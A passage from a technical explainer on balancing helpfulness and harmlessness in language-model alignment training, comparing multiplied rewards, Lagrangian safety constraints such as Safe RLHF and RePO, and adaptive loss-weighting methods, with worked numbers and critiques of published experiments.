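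In the product $hs$, each score acts as the other's weight. This also holds when reinforcement learning compares whole responses. If one response scores $h$ and $s$, and another scores higher by $\Delta h$ and $\Delta s$, the second response's reward is higher by $s\,\Delta h + h\,\Delta s + \Delta h\,\Delta s$. The last term is negligible when the differences are small. The table shows how much an improvement of 0.1 in either score raises the reward for four kinds of response.

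| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Gain from 0.1 more helpfulness | Gain from 0.1 more safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but mostly unsafe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Partial and borderline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | already at the maximum |
| Poor on both counts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the safety score is near zero, extra helpfulness adds almost nothing to the reward, and the model can gain only by becoming safer. The reverse holds for a response that is safe but useless. The weights therefore change from response to response without a separate algorithm. When both scores are near zero, both weights are too, and the reward is almost flat. GRPO then amplifies the small differences that remain within a group, including grading errors.

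If the two scores are probabilities of being good, Wang and colleagues' sum of log-sigmoid terms is the logarithm of OpenAI's product, because $\log(h \cdot s) = \log h + \log s$. Both methods therefore rank responses in the same order, but they space them differently. Responses with products of 0.01 and 0.02 are almost tied under the product, while the logarithm puts them as far apart as 0.4 and 0.8. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of the product, falls between the two methods. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it as a smooth substitute for the lowest score when training models that design molecules.

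If both scores could only be 0 or 1, their product would equal the smaller of the two. Training on the smaller score led to a collapse into nine-token guesses in Li and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's version guards against this by using graded scores, so partial success earns some reward. It also counts good refusals as helpful, so the model can usually find a response that scores well on both, even when it shouldn't do what the user asked.

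### The safe-completion experiments

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested their approach by training two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. They trained one model with the older method, in which it decides whether to comply or refuse, and the other to give "safe-completions", which are as helpful as the policy allows. They then drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four responses per prompt from each model, and had a reasoning model grade them.

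The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher on malicious prompts. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it matched the other model's safety and scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness.

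Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

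The safety gain is small but statistically significant, and the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The gain in helpfulness is much larger.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the grading scale, which gave 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to safety advice and 3 to useful alternatives. A model can gain a point or more by adding a sentence or two of alternatives to its refusals, without answering anything it previously refused. The graders also averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of answers. The human comparison is more convincing because reviewers saw both responses side by side and chose the more helpful one.

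None of these results shows that multiplying the scores works better than adding them. The safe-completion model also had different supervised examples, which taught it to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity required the model to refuse requests that looked like attempts to get advice on wrongdoing, while under the new one the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. The new reward also credited good refusals. Any of these changes could have made the model more helpful even with a weighted sum. To isolate the effect of multiplying, the researchers would have had to train another model with the same examples, policy and scores, but add the scores.

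OpenAI's comparison of two released models is even harder to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3, a model trained on refusals, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

### What the scores have to mean

A weighted sum is sensitive to the units of each score but not to its zero point, and the reverse is true of a product. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten makes every product ten times as large, which GRPO cancels, but adding a constant to every helpfulness score can change which response wins. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.40, so the more helpful response wins. If a more lenient grader compresses all helpfulness scores into the range from 0.5 to 1, 0.9 becomes 0.95 and 0.5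 becomes 0.75. The products become 0.475 and 0.60, so the safer response wins, even though the grader still ranks the responses in the same order for helpfulness.

Developers therefore can't multiply ordinary reward model scores, which have an arbitrary zero point and can be negative. A useless and harmful response with scores of −5 and −5 would get a product of 25. Standardized rewards have the same problem, since about half of them are negative. A developer who wants a product must therefore multiply first and standardize afterwards. OpenAI's safety score avoids this problem because one end of its scale always means full compliance with a written policy and the other always means a severe violation.

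Multiplying the scores also lets grading errors in one objective affect the other. If the safety grader gives a harmless answer to a medical question 0.2 instead of 1, the model loses 80% of its reward, and further improvements in helpfulness raise the reward only a fifth as much. In a sum, the same error would lower the reward by 0.8 points but leave the gain from better help unchanged. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), which also trains models towards a product of safety and helpfulness, notes that the choice of reward model can change which response in a pair counts as better, as well as the gap between them.

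Multiplying the scores also allows trade-offs between objectives. A response that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets a reward of 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 for a response that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Squaring the safety score would reverse the order, with rewards of 0.25 and 0.38. But the developer then has to choose the exponent, which acts as another weight, and with any fixed exponent, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still offset a small loss of safety.

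## Treating harmlessness as a constraint

Whether developers add rewards or multiply them, they can't easily tell in advance how much harm a given weight, reference score or exponent will allow. With a constraint, they instead set the acceptable amount of harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit.

Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, a score that is higher the more harmful the response is, and let $d$ be the limit. The problem is

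$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

Gradient methods can't handle the limit directly, so researchers move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big).$$

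Training raises this Lagrangian by changing the model and lowers it by changing $\lambda$. If the average cost is above the limit, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian, so the multiplier keeps growing and a model that exceeds the limit cannot be a solution. If the cost is below the limit, the Lagrangian is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only helpfulness and the KL penalty.

In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first holds $\lambda$ fixed and trains the model for one or a few steps on the reward $r - \lambda c$. It then measures the average cost $\bar c$ of the model's responses and changes the multiplier, with step size $\alpha$:

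$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar c - d)\big).$$

Suppose a harmful response has a harm score of 1 and any other response has a score of 0, the limit is 1%, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 5. If 11% of responses are harmful, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5, and the next model update penalizes harm 50% more.

### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

The model update is an ordinary weighted sum, so a developer who already knew the final $\lambda$ could in principle use it as a fixed weight, but that value is hard to find. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example that shows how sensitive the outcome can be to this weight. Restated as a limit on harm, the example has one prompt and two possible responses, a harmful one with a reward of 1 and a harmless one with a reward of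 0. The reference model gives the harmful response 30% of the time, the limit is also 30%, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

For a fixed multiplier, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of the harmful response by $e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}$. The right multiplier is therefore exactly 1. The best policy gives the harmful response 76% of the time with a multiplier of 0.9 and 5% of the time with 1.1. Real training covers many prompts with different stakes, so the rate changes more gradually with the multiplier, but a limit of "at most 30%" is still much easier to choose than the multiplier that produces it.

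With a constraint, the best model also doesn't depend on the units used to measure cost. If a developer multiplies every cost and the limit by ten, the right Lagrange multiplier is a tenth as large and the best model is the same.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach from safe reinforcement learning to RLHF and has since become a standard baseline for GAPO and other methods. Paid workers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness) than when asked for one overall preference (61.7%).

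The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model, with the loss

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is now the more harmful of the two responses and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Without them, a limit on the average cost would have no fixed meaning.

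Dai and colleagues trained with PPO and divided the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$. Helpfulness then has weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost has weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a growing $\lambda$ shifts the balance without making the updates ever larger. They updated the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and used a moving average of the cost to reduce noise.

Safe RLHF ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Harmful responses on the paper's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons judged by people, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

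We can't attribute all of the improvement to the constraint, because each round also used new labels and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from their own red-teaming. They tested the constraint more directly by comparing Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF. This is encouraging, but only two of the seven weights were in the useful range, and a finer search around them might have narrowed the gap.

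### Constraints against over-optimized rewards

Slightly earlier the same month, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) published *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which used constraints to keep training from pushing a reward too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Once either reward passed a certain score, the replies got worse on a separate set of quality measures.

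Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used those scores as targets. Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to hit its target exactly. If a reward exceeded its target, its multiplier could turn negative and push it back down. This method gave better final quality than PPO with tuned fixed weights, and quality held up better when training ran three times as long. But setting the targets 10% too high or too low hurt the results, and finding the right ones took about ten training runs, as many as tuning the fixed weights. The researchers later found targets within a single run by checking the quality measures during training. Here a target was no easier to choose than a weight, because it had no meaning outside the reward it applied to.

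### How scale returns

Safe RLHF uses PPO. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, and found that here too it matters whether the reward and costs are standardized before or after they are added. They use yes/no costs, so each limit is the share of responses that may break a rule. Their multipliers and the weight on the reward, $\lambda_R$, always sum to 1.

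The obvious procedure combines the reward $R$ and the costs $C_k$ into $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$ and then standardizes $S$ within the group. Write $Z_R$ and $Z_k$ for the reward and costs standardized on their own, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_k$ for their standard deviations, and $\sigma_S$ for that of the mixture. Since $R - \text{mean}(R) = \sigma_R Z_R$, and likewise for each cost, the advantage is

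$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\, \sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\, Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\, \sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\, Z_k.$$

Each multiplier is thus rescaled by the ratio of its cost's standard deviation to the mixture's. If a share $p$ of responses incur a yes/no cost, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table is for a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one cost uncorrelated with it, each weighted 0.5.

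| Responses that break the rule | Standard deviation of the cost | Weight on standardized reward | Weight on standardized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

As in a plain sum of rewards, the safety signal weakens as the model gets safer. The multiplier responds to the actual violation rate, so it can rise to compensate, but this takes time. If violations then become common again, the cost's standard deviation recovers and the enlarged multiplier gives safety much more weight than intended.

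The shift in the table comes from the separate standard deviations. Girgis and colleagues attribute much of it to the shared denominator $\sigma_S$, which changes whenever any multiplier does. But as with CorrGRPO, a shared denominator can't alter the balance within a group.

The repair is the one that MO-GRPO and GDPO use for ordinary rewards, which is to standardize first and combine afterwards:

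$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k.$$

Now a multiplier of 0.5 gives the standardized cost a weight of 0.5 whether violations are common or rare.

### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

The first test used a simple grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Standardizing first gave steadier learning over five runs, and violations settled near the limit. Combining first made learning less stable and drove violations almost to zero early on, even with small multipliers, so the distortion can also make a constraint too strict. Violations near the limit satisfy the constraint, and the agent gains nothing under it by being safer than that. A developer who wants fewer violations has to set a lower limit.

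In the second test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. They rewarded progress and comfort, and required the model to meet each of three requirements in 99% of cases: avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and travel in the correct direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the model breaks a hard rule.

| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, harder synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
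|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights tried | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

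When the researchers combined the reward and constraint terms first, the multiplier for the drivable area climbed nearly to its maximum and the weight on the reward approached zero. Even so, the model never met the drivable-area limit during training, and for a long time it kept getting better at making progress. With the repair, it responded within about 1,000 steps. Training directly on the overall score, a product of hard yes/no checks, left the model worse than it started. The constrained methods clearly beat the fixed weights, but the researchers tried only two sets of weights, and both made the model worse than no reinforcement learning.

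The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers made short answers the main objective and placed limits on wrong answers, bad formatting and answers that weren't whole numbers. The table gives each model's accuracy on test problems next to the accuracy it had to reach in training.

| Model size | Required in training | GDPO | PPO with multipliers | Combined first | Standardized first |
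|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Brevity can dominate training, as it did in the largest GDPO model, whose answers averaged 127 tokens, against 257 for the repaired method. A larger weight on correctness might have prevented that. The models met their limits on the training problems, but the repaired method fell short by 4 to 10 points on new ones (compare the second column). A developer who sets a limit on harm should expect some shortfall on new prompts too.

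*SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training robot arms, already uses the repaired order. The paper reports that its robots completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative on its main benchmark. The system also trains entirely inside a model that predicts video, so the gain can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

### What the repair gives up

Girgis and colleagues concede that standardizing first does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The original penalizes every violation by the same amount, $\lambda_k$. The standardized version penalizes it by $\lambda_k/\sigma_k$, and $\sigma_k$ differs between prompts. If half the responses to one prompt break the rule and 1% of the responses to another do, a violation on the second prompt is penalized five times as heavily. Dividing the reward by its own standard deviation likewise makes the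 reward's weight vary between prompts.

Despite its faults, combining first keeps the original relative weight of reward and cost within each group. Both methods aim for the right limit because the multiplier update uses the real violation rate. But with the repair, the model that meets the limit may not be the most helpful one that could, because training may focus on prompts where removing a violation sacrifices a lot of reward. On the evidence so far, the more responsive multiplier seems worth that possible loss of helpfulness.

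### Multipliers that overshoot

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows as long as harm is above the limit, so by the time harm has come down to the limit, $\lambda$ may be well above the value needed to keep it there. The model then becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ slowly falls, and harm returns. With a strict limit, $\lambda$ can rise far faster than it can fall. For example, if each response is scored as harmful or harmless and the limit is 1%, the share of harmful responses can exceed the limit by up to 99 percentage points but fall below it by only 1.

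Li, Ju and Shroff point out that the standard theoretical guarantees cover the average of all the models produced during training, whereas a developer releases the last one. In their two-response example, the standard updates never settle. To remedy this, they extrapolate the violation, using $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current excess over the limit and $g_{t-1}$ is the previous one. If the excess has dropped from 10 points to 6, the multiplier update uses 2 instead of 6, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the model reaches the limit.

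They tested this on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The extrapolated version met the safety limit, while the standard one ended less safe. However, they deliberately chose settings to make the standard method unstable, with a learning rate about five times that of Dai and colleagues and a multiplier step size at least twelve times theirs. The result therefore shows that extrapolation tolerates bad settings, but not that the standard method fails under ordinary ones. Moskovitz and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, squeezing each multiplier into a fixed range.

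Other researchers avoid learning a multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its parameters.

### What an average limit permits

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, so an extra-polite answer to a harmless question can make up for dangerous advice. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

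Their method, RePO, penalizes the average of $\max(c, 0)$ instead. In the example that average is 2.5, and it reaches zero only when no response is harmful. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models, scoring responses with the cost model from training and, on a partly different set of prompts, with GPT-4.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
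|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero, but 23% of responses were still harmful by the cost model's standard. The Alpaca results are the better test of RePO because the two methods' average costs are close. With Alpaca, the share of harmful responses fell from 9.4% under Safe RLHF to 3.9% under RePO. RePO also scored higher than Safe RLHF for helpfulness on both models.

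Even RePO's penalty is an average, so minimizing it may trade many mild failures for one severe one. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs by comparing it with a reference model's, which lets a developer put extra weight on the worst cases. Safe RLHF also offers no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method that aims to guarantee this with high probability.

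The limit on average cost can also be hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Under their cost model, a single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful. But an average of −3 could mean that every response scores −3, or that 90% score −5 and 10% score 15. The labels determine where zero falls on the scale, but the size of a unit depends on how the cost model was trained. They trained a new cost model in each round, so −3 may not have meant the same thing in the second and third rounds.

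Yes/no costs make the limit easy to interpret, but they count a tactless remark and instructions for a weapon as one violation each unless the developer gives them separate limits. If the model can't meet one of several limits, however, that limit's multiplier keeps rising and reduces the relative weight of everything else. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints can then stall completely. They therefore required 75% accuracy from their smallest mathematics model and 95% from their largest, because the developer has to know roughly what a model can achieve before setting the limit.

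## Adjusting the weights during training

A Lagrange multiplier changes during training to enforce a limit set by the developer. Other methods set no limit. They still minimize a weighted sum of the losses, but adjust the weights using measurements such as the current losses or gradient lengths. Researchers developed the best-known of these methods for networks that learn several tasks at once, often from images. The table describes three of them.

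| Method | Input | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | level of each loss | weight close to one over the loss | a low loss gets a high weight |
| GroupDRO | level of each loss | multiply each weight by a factor that grows with the loss | the highest loss gains weight |
| GradNorm | gradient lengths, and the share of each starting loss that remains | move each weighted gradient towards a target length | gradients get similar lengths, and slow learners get longer ones |

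Uncertainty weighting lowers the weight of an objective with a high loss, whereas GroupDRO raises it. The two methods rely on conflicting interpretations of a high loss, and at most one of those interpretations can be correct.

### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed uncertainty weighting in 2018. They assumed that each task's labels contain noise of an unknown size $\sigma_k$, and that a noisier task deserves less weight. If the loss $L_k$ is an absolute error and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, the total to minimize is

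$$\sum_k \left(\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k} + \log \sigma_k\right).$$

The first term falls as $\sigma_k$ grows, and the second stops $\sigma_k$ from growing without limit. The network learns $\sigma_k$ by gradient descent, along with its other parameters.

Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out the values that this process is heading for. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_k$ to zero gives

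$$-\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_k} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma_k = L_k.$$

The best weight is therefore $1/L_k$. Substituting this into the total gives $\sum_k (1 + \log L_k)$, so the method amounts to minimizing the sum of the log losses. Multiplying a loss by $c$ only adds the constant $\log c$, which has no gradient. For squared errors and cross-entropy, the same steps give a weight of $1/(2L_k)$.

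The logarithm makes equal proportional improvements count the same, so cutting one loss from 2 to 1 matters as much as cutting another from 0.02 to 0.01.

### Losses multiplied by 10,000, 0.1 and 1

In practice, the method is unaffected by rescaling only if the weights reach their best values quickly. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this with networks that label objects in photographs of rooms, estimate depth and estimate which way each surface faces. They multiplied the three losses by 10,000, 0.1 and 1. The table shows the average change in error compared with a separate network for each task, so lower is better. "Learned" means the original method, and "computed" means setting each weight to one over the loss in every batch.

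| Network | Learned, original losses | Learned, rescaled losses | Computed, original losses | Computed, rescaled losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | −0.3% | 41.9% | 0.0% | −2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | −7.2% | 2.4% | −9.1% | −8.5% |
| ResNet-101 | −10.4% | 0.3% | −11.9% | −12.6% |

The computed weights compensated for the rescaling. The researchers ran the rescaled experiment only once per network, so the small differences between the last two columns are probably noise. The learned weights changed too slowly, and in SegNet the enlarged loss made up nearly 100% of the weighted total. Even with the original losses, learned weights with poor initial values took about 100 of the 400 passes through the data to recover.

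The researchers note that real losses rarely differ this much. They recommend a third version, which passes the values of $1/L_k$ through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that sum to one. This version beat the plain computed weights in every comparison, but its weights again depend on the losses' units. With a softmax temperature of 1 and losses of 0.5 and 1, the smaller loss gets 73% of the weight. If both losses are ten times as large, it gets 52%.

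### Bounded precision weighting

In August 2026, Subedi proposed another way to stop the weights from lagging behind the losses. The method takes the logarithm of every loss in the batch and computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\varsigma$. Each of the $T$ objectives also has one learned number, $\theta_i$, which sets its position inside a band around the mean:

$$s_i = \mu + \varsigma\,\tau\,\big(2\sigma(\theta_i) - 1\big), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{T-1} + 0.1.$$

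Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the weights are proportional to $e^{-s_i}$. The band moves with the losses in each batch, so a change of scale affects the weights immediately, and its edges limit how far $\theta_i$ can move a weight. With losses of 1,000 and 1, for example, the ratio between the weights can reach about 2,000 in either direction. The method sets $\theta_i$ on the first batch so that the weights start inversely proportional to the losses, as before, which gives a ratio of 1,000 in favor of the smaller loss in this example.

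On the synthetic problem where uncertainty weighting's score fell from 0.780 to 0.637, the bounded method's score stayed between 0.777 and 0.784 at every multiplier up to 1,000. Subedi also proves that the method's weights don't change when every loss grows by the same factor. This guarantee is narrow, because a common factor doesn't create a mismatch between the losses.

In a harder test with increasingly unequal tasks, the bounded method's score fell from 0.743 to 0.543, and uncertainty weighting's fell from 0.738 to 0.499. When the tasks conflicted, uncertainty weighting did slightly better, scoring 0.664 against the bounded method's 0.652. The experiments don't include the most obvious alternative, which is to weight each loss by one over its current value, recomputed in every batch. That rule has no learned parameters and cancels each loss's scale factor, even when the factors differ.

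### What one over the loss does to alignment training

These methods address differences in the units of losses, but alignment losses cause other problems, including one that arises when the model has almost met an objective. For a single preference pair with DPO loss $L$, the gradient is proportional to $1 - e^{-L}$, which shrinks towards zero as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Weighting the loss by $1/L$ cancels this shrinkage.

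| DPO loss | Gradient factor | Weight, $1/L$ | Weighted gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (start of training) | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 100 | 1.00 |

When a weighting rule gives a very large weight to an objective whose loss is close to zero, that objective affects the model more at the end of training than at the start. If a model quickly learns to prefer refusals on the harmlessness data, such a rule keeps training it to refuse even more.

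Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network that recognizes 40 facial attributes, such as baldness. Uncertainty weighting drove most of the training losses almost to zero, and performance on held-out images peaked after 6 of 100 passes through the data. The final error averaged 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal weights.

Another problem is that all DPO losses start at 0.693, so uncertainty weighting gives them equal initial weights however much their gradients differ. Bounded weighting does too, because equal losses shrink its band to almost nothing and leave $\theta_i$ with no influence.

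Finally, the rule treats every high loss as a sign of noise. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained a small network on a complicated function and found that the learned $\sigma$ stayed well above the true noise. Even when the data had no noise, $\sigma$ settled at about 0.17 with the largest dataset. An objective can therefore lose weight because it is hard to learn, even if its labels are reliable.

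### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the opposite assumption. It treats a high loss as a sign of neglect and tries to minimize the worst loss instead of the sum. After each batch, it updates the weights by

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta_w L_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta_w L_j}},$$

where $\eta_w$ sets how fast they move. If two losses stay at 0.9 and 0.4 and $\eta_w$ is 0.1, the ratio between their weights grows by 5% per step and reaches 148 after 100 steps. Normally the heavier objective improves before then, and the weights settle once the losses are equal.

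Noisy labels can prevent the losses from ever becoming equal. Suppose judges split 90 to 10 on every harmlessness pair and 60 to 40 on every honesty pair. The lowest loss any model can reach is then 0.33 for harmlessness and 0.67 for honesty. A model that has learned everything in both datasets still has a higher loss for honesty, so GroupDRO keeps moving weight to honesty. If the weights start equal, honesty has 32 times the weight of harmlessness after 100 steps at the same rate.

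A developer could first subtract the lowest reachable loss from each objective's loss, but estimating that minimum usually means training a separate model on each objective. GroupDRO is also sensitive to the scale of the losses, since multiplying one by ten can make it the largest. With DPO losses, GroupDRO initially gives the objectives equal weight, as uncertainty weighting does.

### GradNorm

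Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, used the lengths of the gradients instead, which measure more directly how hard each objective pushes. For every task, GradNorm computes the length of the weighted gradient, $G_i = w_i \|\nabla L_i\|$. It also computes the share of the starting loss that remains, $L_i(t)/L_i(0)$, and divides it by the average share across tasks to get $r_i$. A task that has made less progress than the others has an $r_i$ above 1. The target length is

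$$\text{mean}(G) \times r_i^{\alpha}.$$

The algorithm moves each weight so that $G_i$ gets closer to its target, then rescales the weights to sum to the number of tasks. With $\alpha = 0$, all gradients have the same target length. A larger $\alpha$ raises the target length for tasks that lag behind.

In the earlier example with gradients of length 10 and 1 at an angle of 120 degrees, $\alpha = 0$ gives weights of 0.18 for helpfulness and 1.82 for harmlessness. The ratio of the harmlessness weight to the helpfulness weight is then 10, which is within the range of 5 to 20 where both objectives improve.

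Chen and colleagues first tried GradNorm on two similar synthetic tasks, one with outputs 100 times as large as the other's. Equal loss weights kept the network from learning the task with smaller outputs, and GradNorm corrected this. They then trained a network on photographs of rooms.

| Method | Depth error | Segmentation error | Surface direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 1.038 | 70.0 | 0.169 |
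| Equal weights | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Fixed weights taken from GradNorm | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks. The last row suggests most of the gain came from finding a better balance, not from changing the weights during training. Measuring gradients only at the last layer the tasks share kept the extra training time to about 5%. Helpfulness and harmlessness share every layer of a language model, so a developer would have to choose where to measure.

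GradNorm can correct the imbalance at the start of DPO training because it measures gradients, which can differ even when the losses are equal. Its measure of progress, the fraction of the starting loss that remains, is less reliable. In the example with split judges, a fully trained model still has 47% of its starting loss for harmlessness and 97% for honesty. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the target gradient for honesty is three times as long as the one for harmlessness, although both objectives are fully trained. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes that error, but GradNorm then scales up the small gradient of a finished objective to match the others, and much of that gradient is noise.

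### Weighting rewards by their variation

In reinforcement learning, the weights can depend on how each reward is distributed in the batch. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once almost every response earns a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. They weight each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores in the batch divided by their mean.

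They tested this on tool calling, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while most of the improvement in formatting came later, so the method shifted weight towards formatting. The table gives overall accuracy on a tool-use benchmark.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with moving weights | GDPO | GDPO with moving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
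| 3 billion parameters | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains are consistent but small, at 1 percentage point or less in three of the four comparisons and 1.04 in the other.

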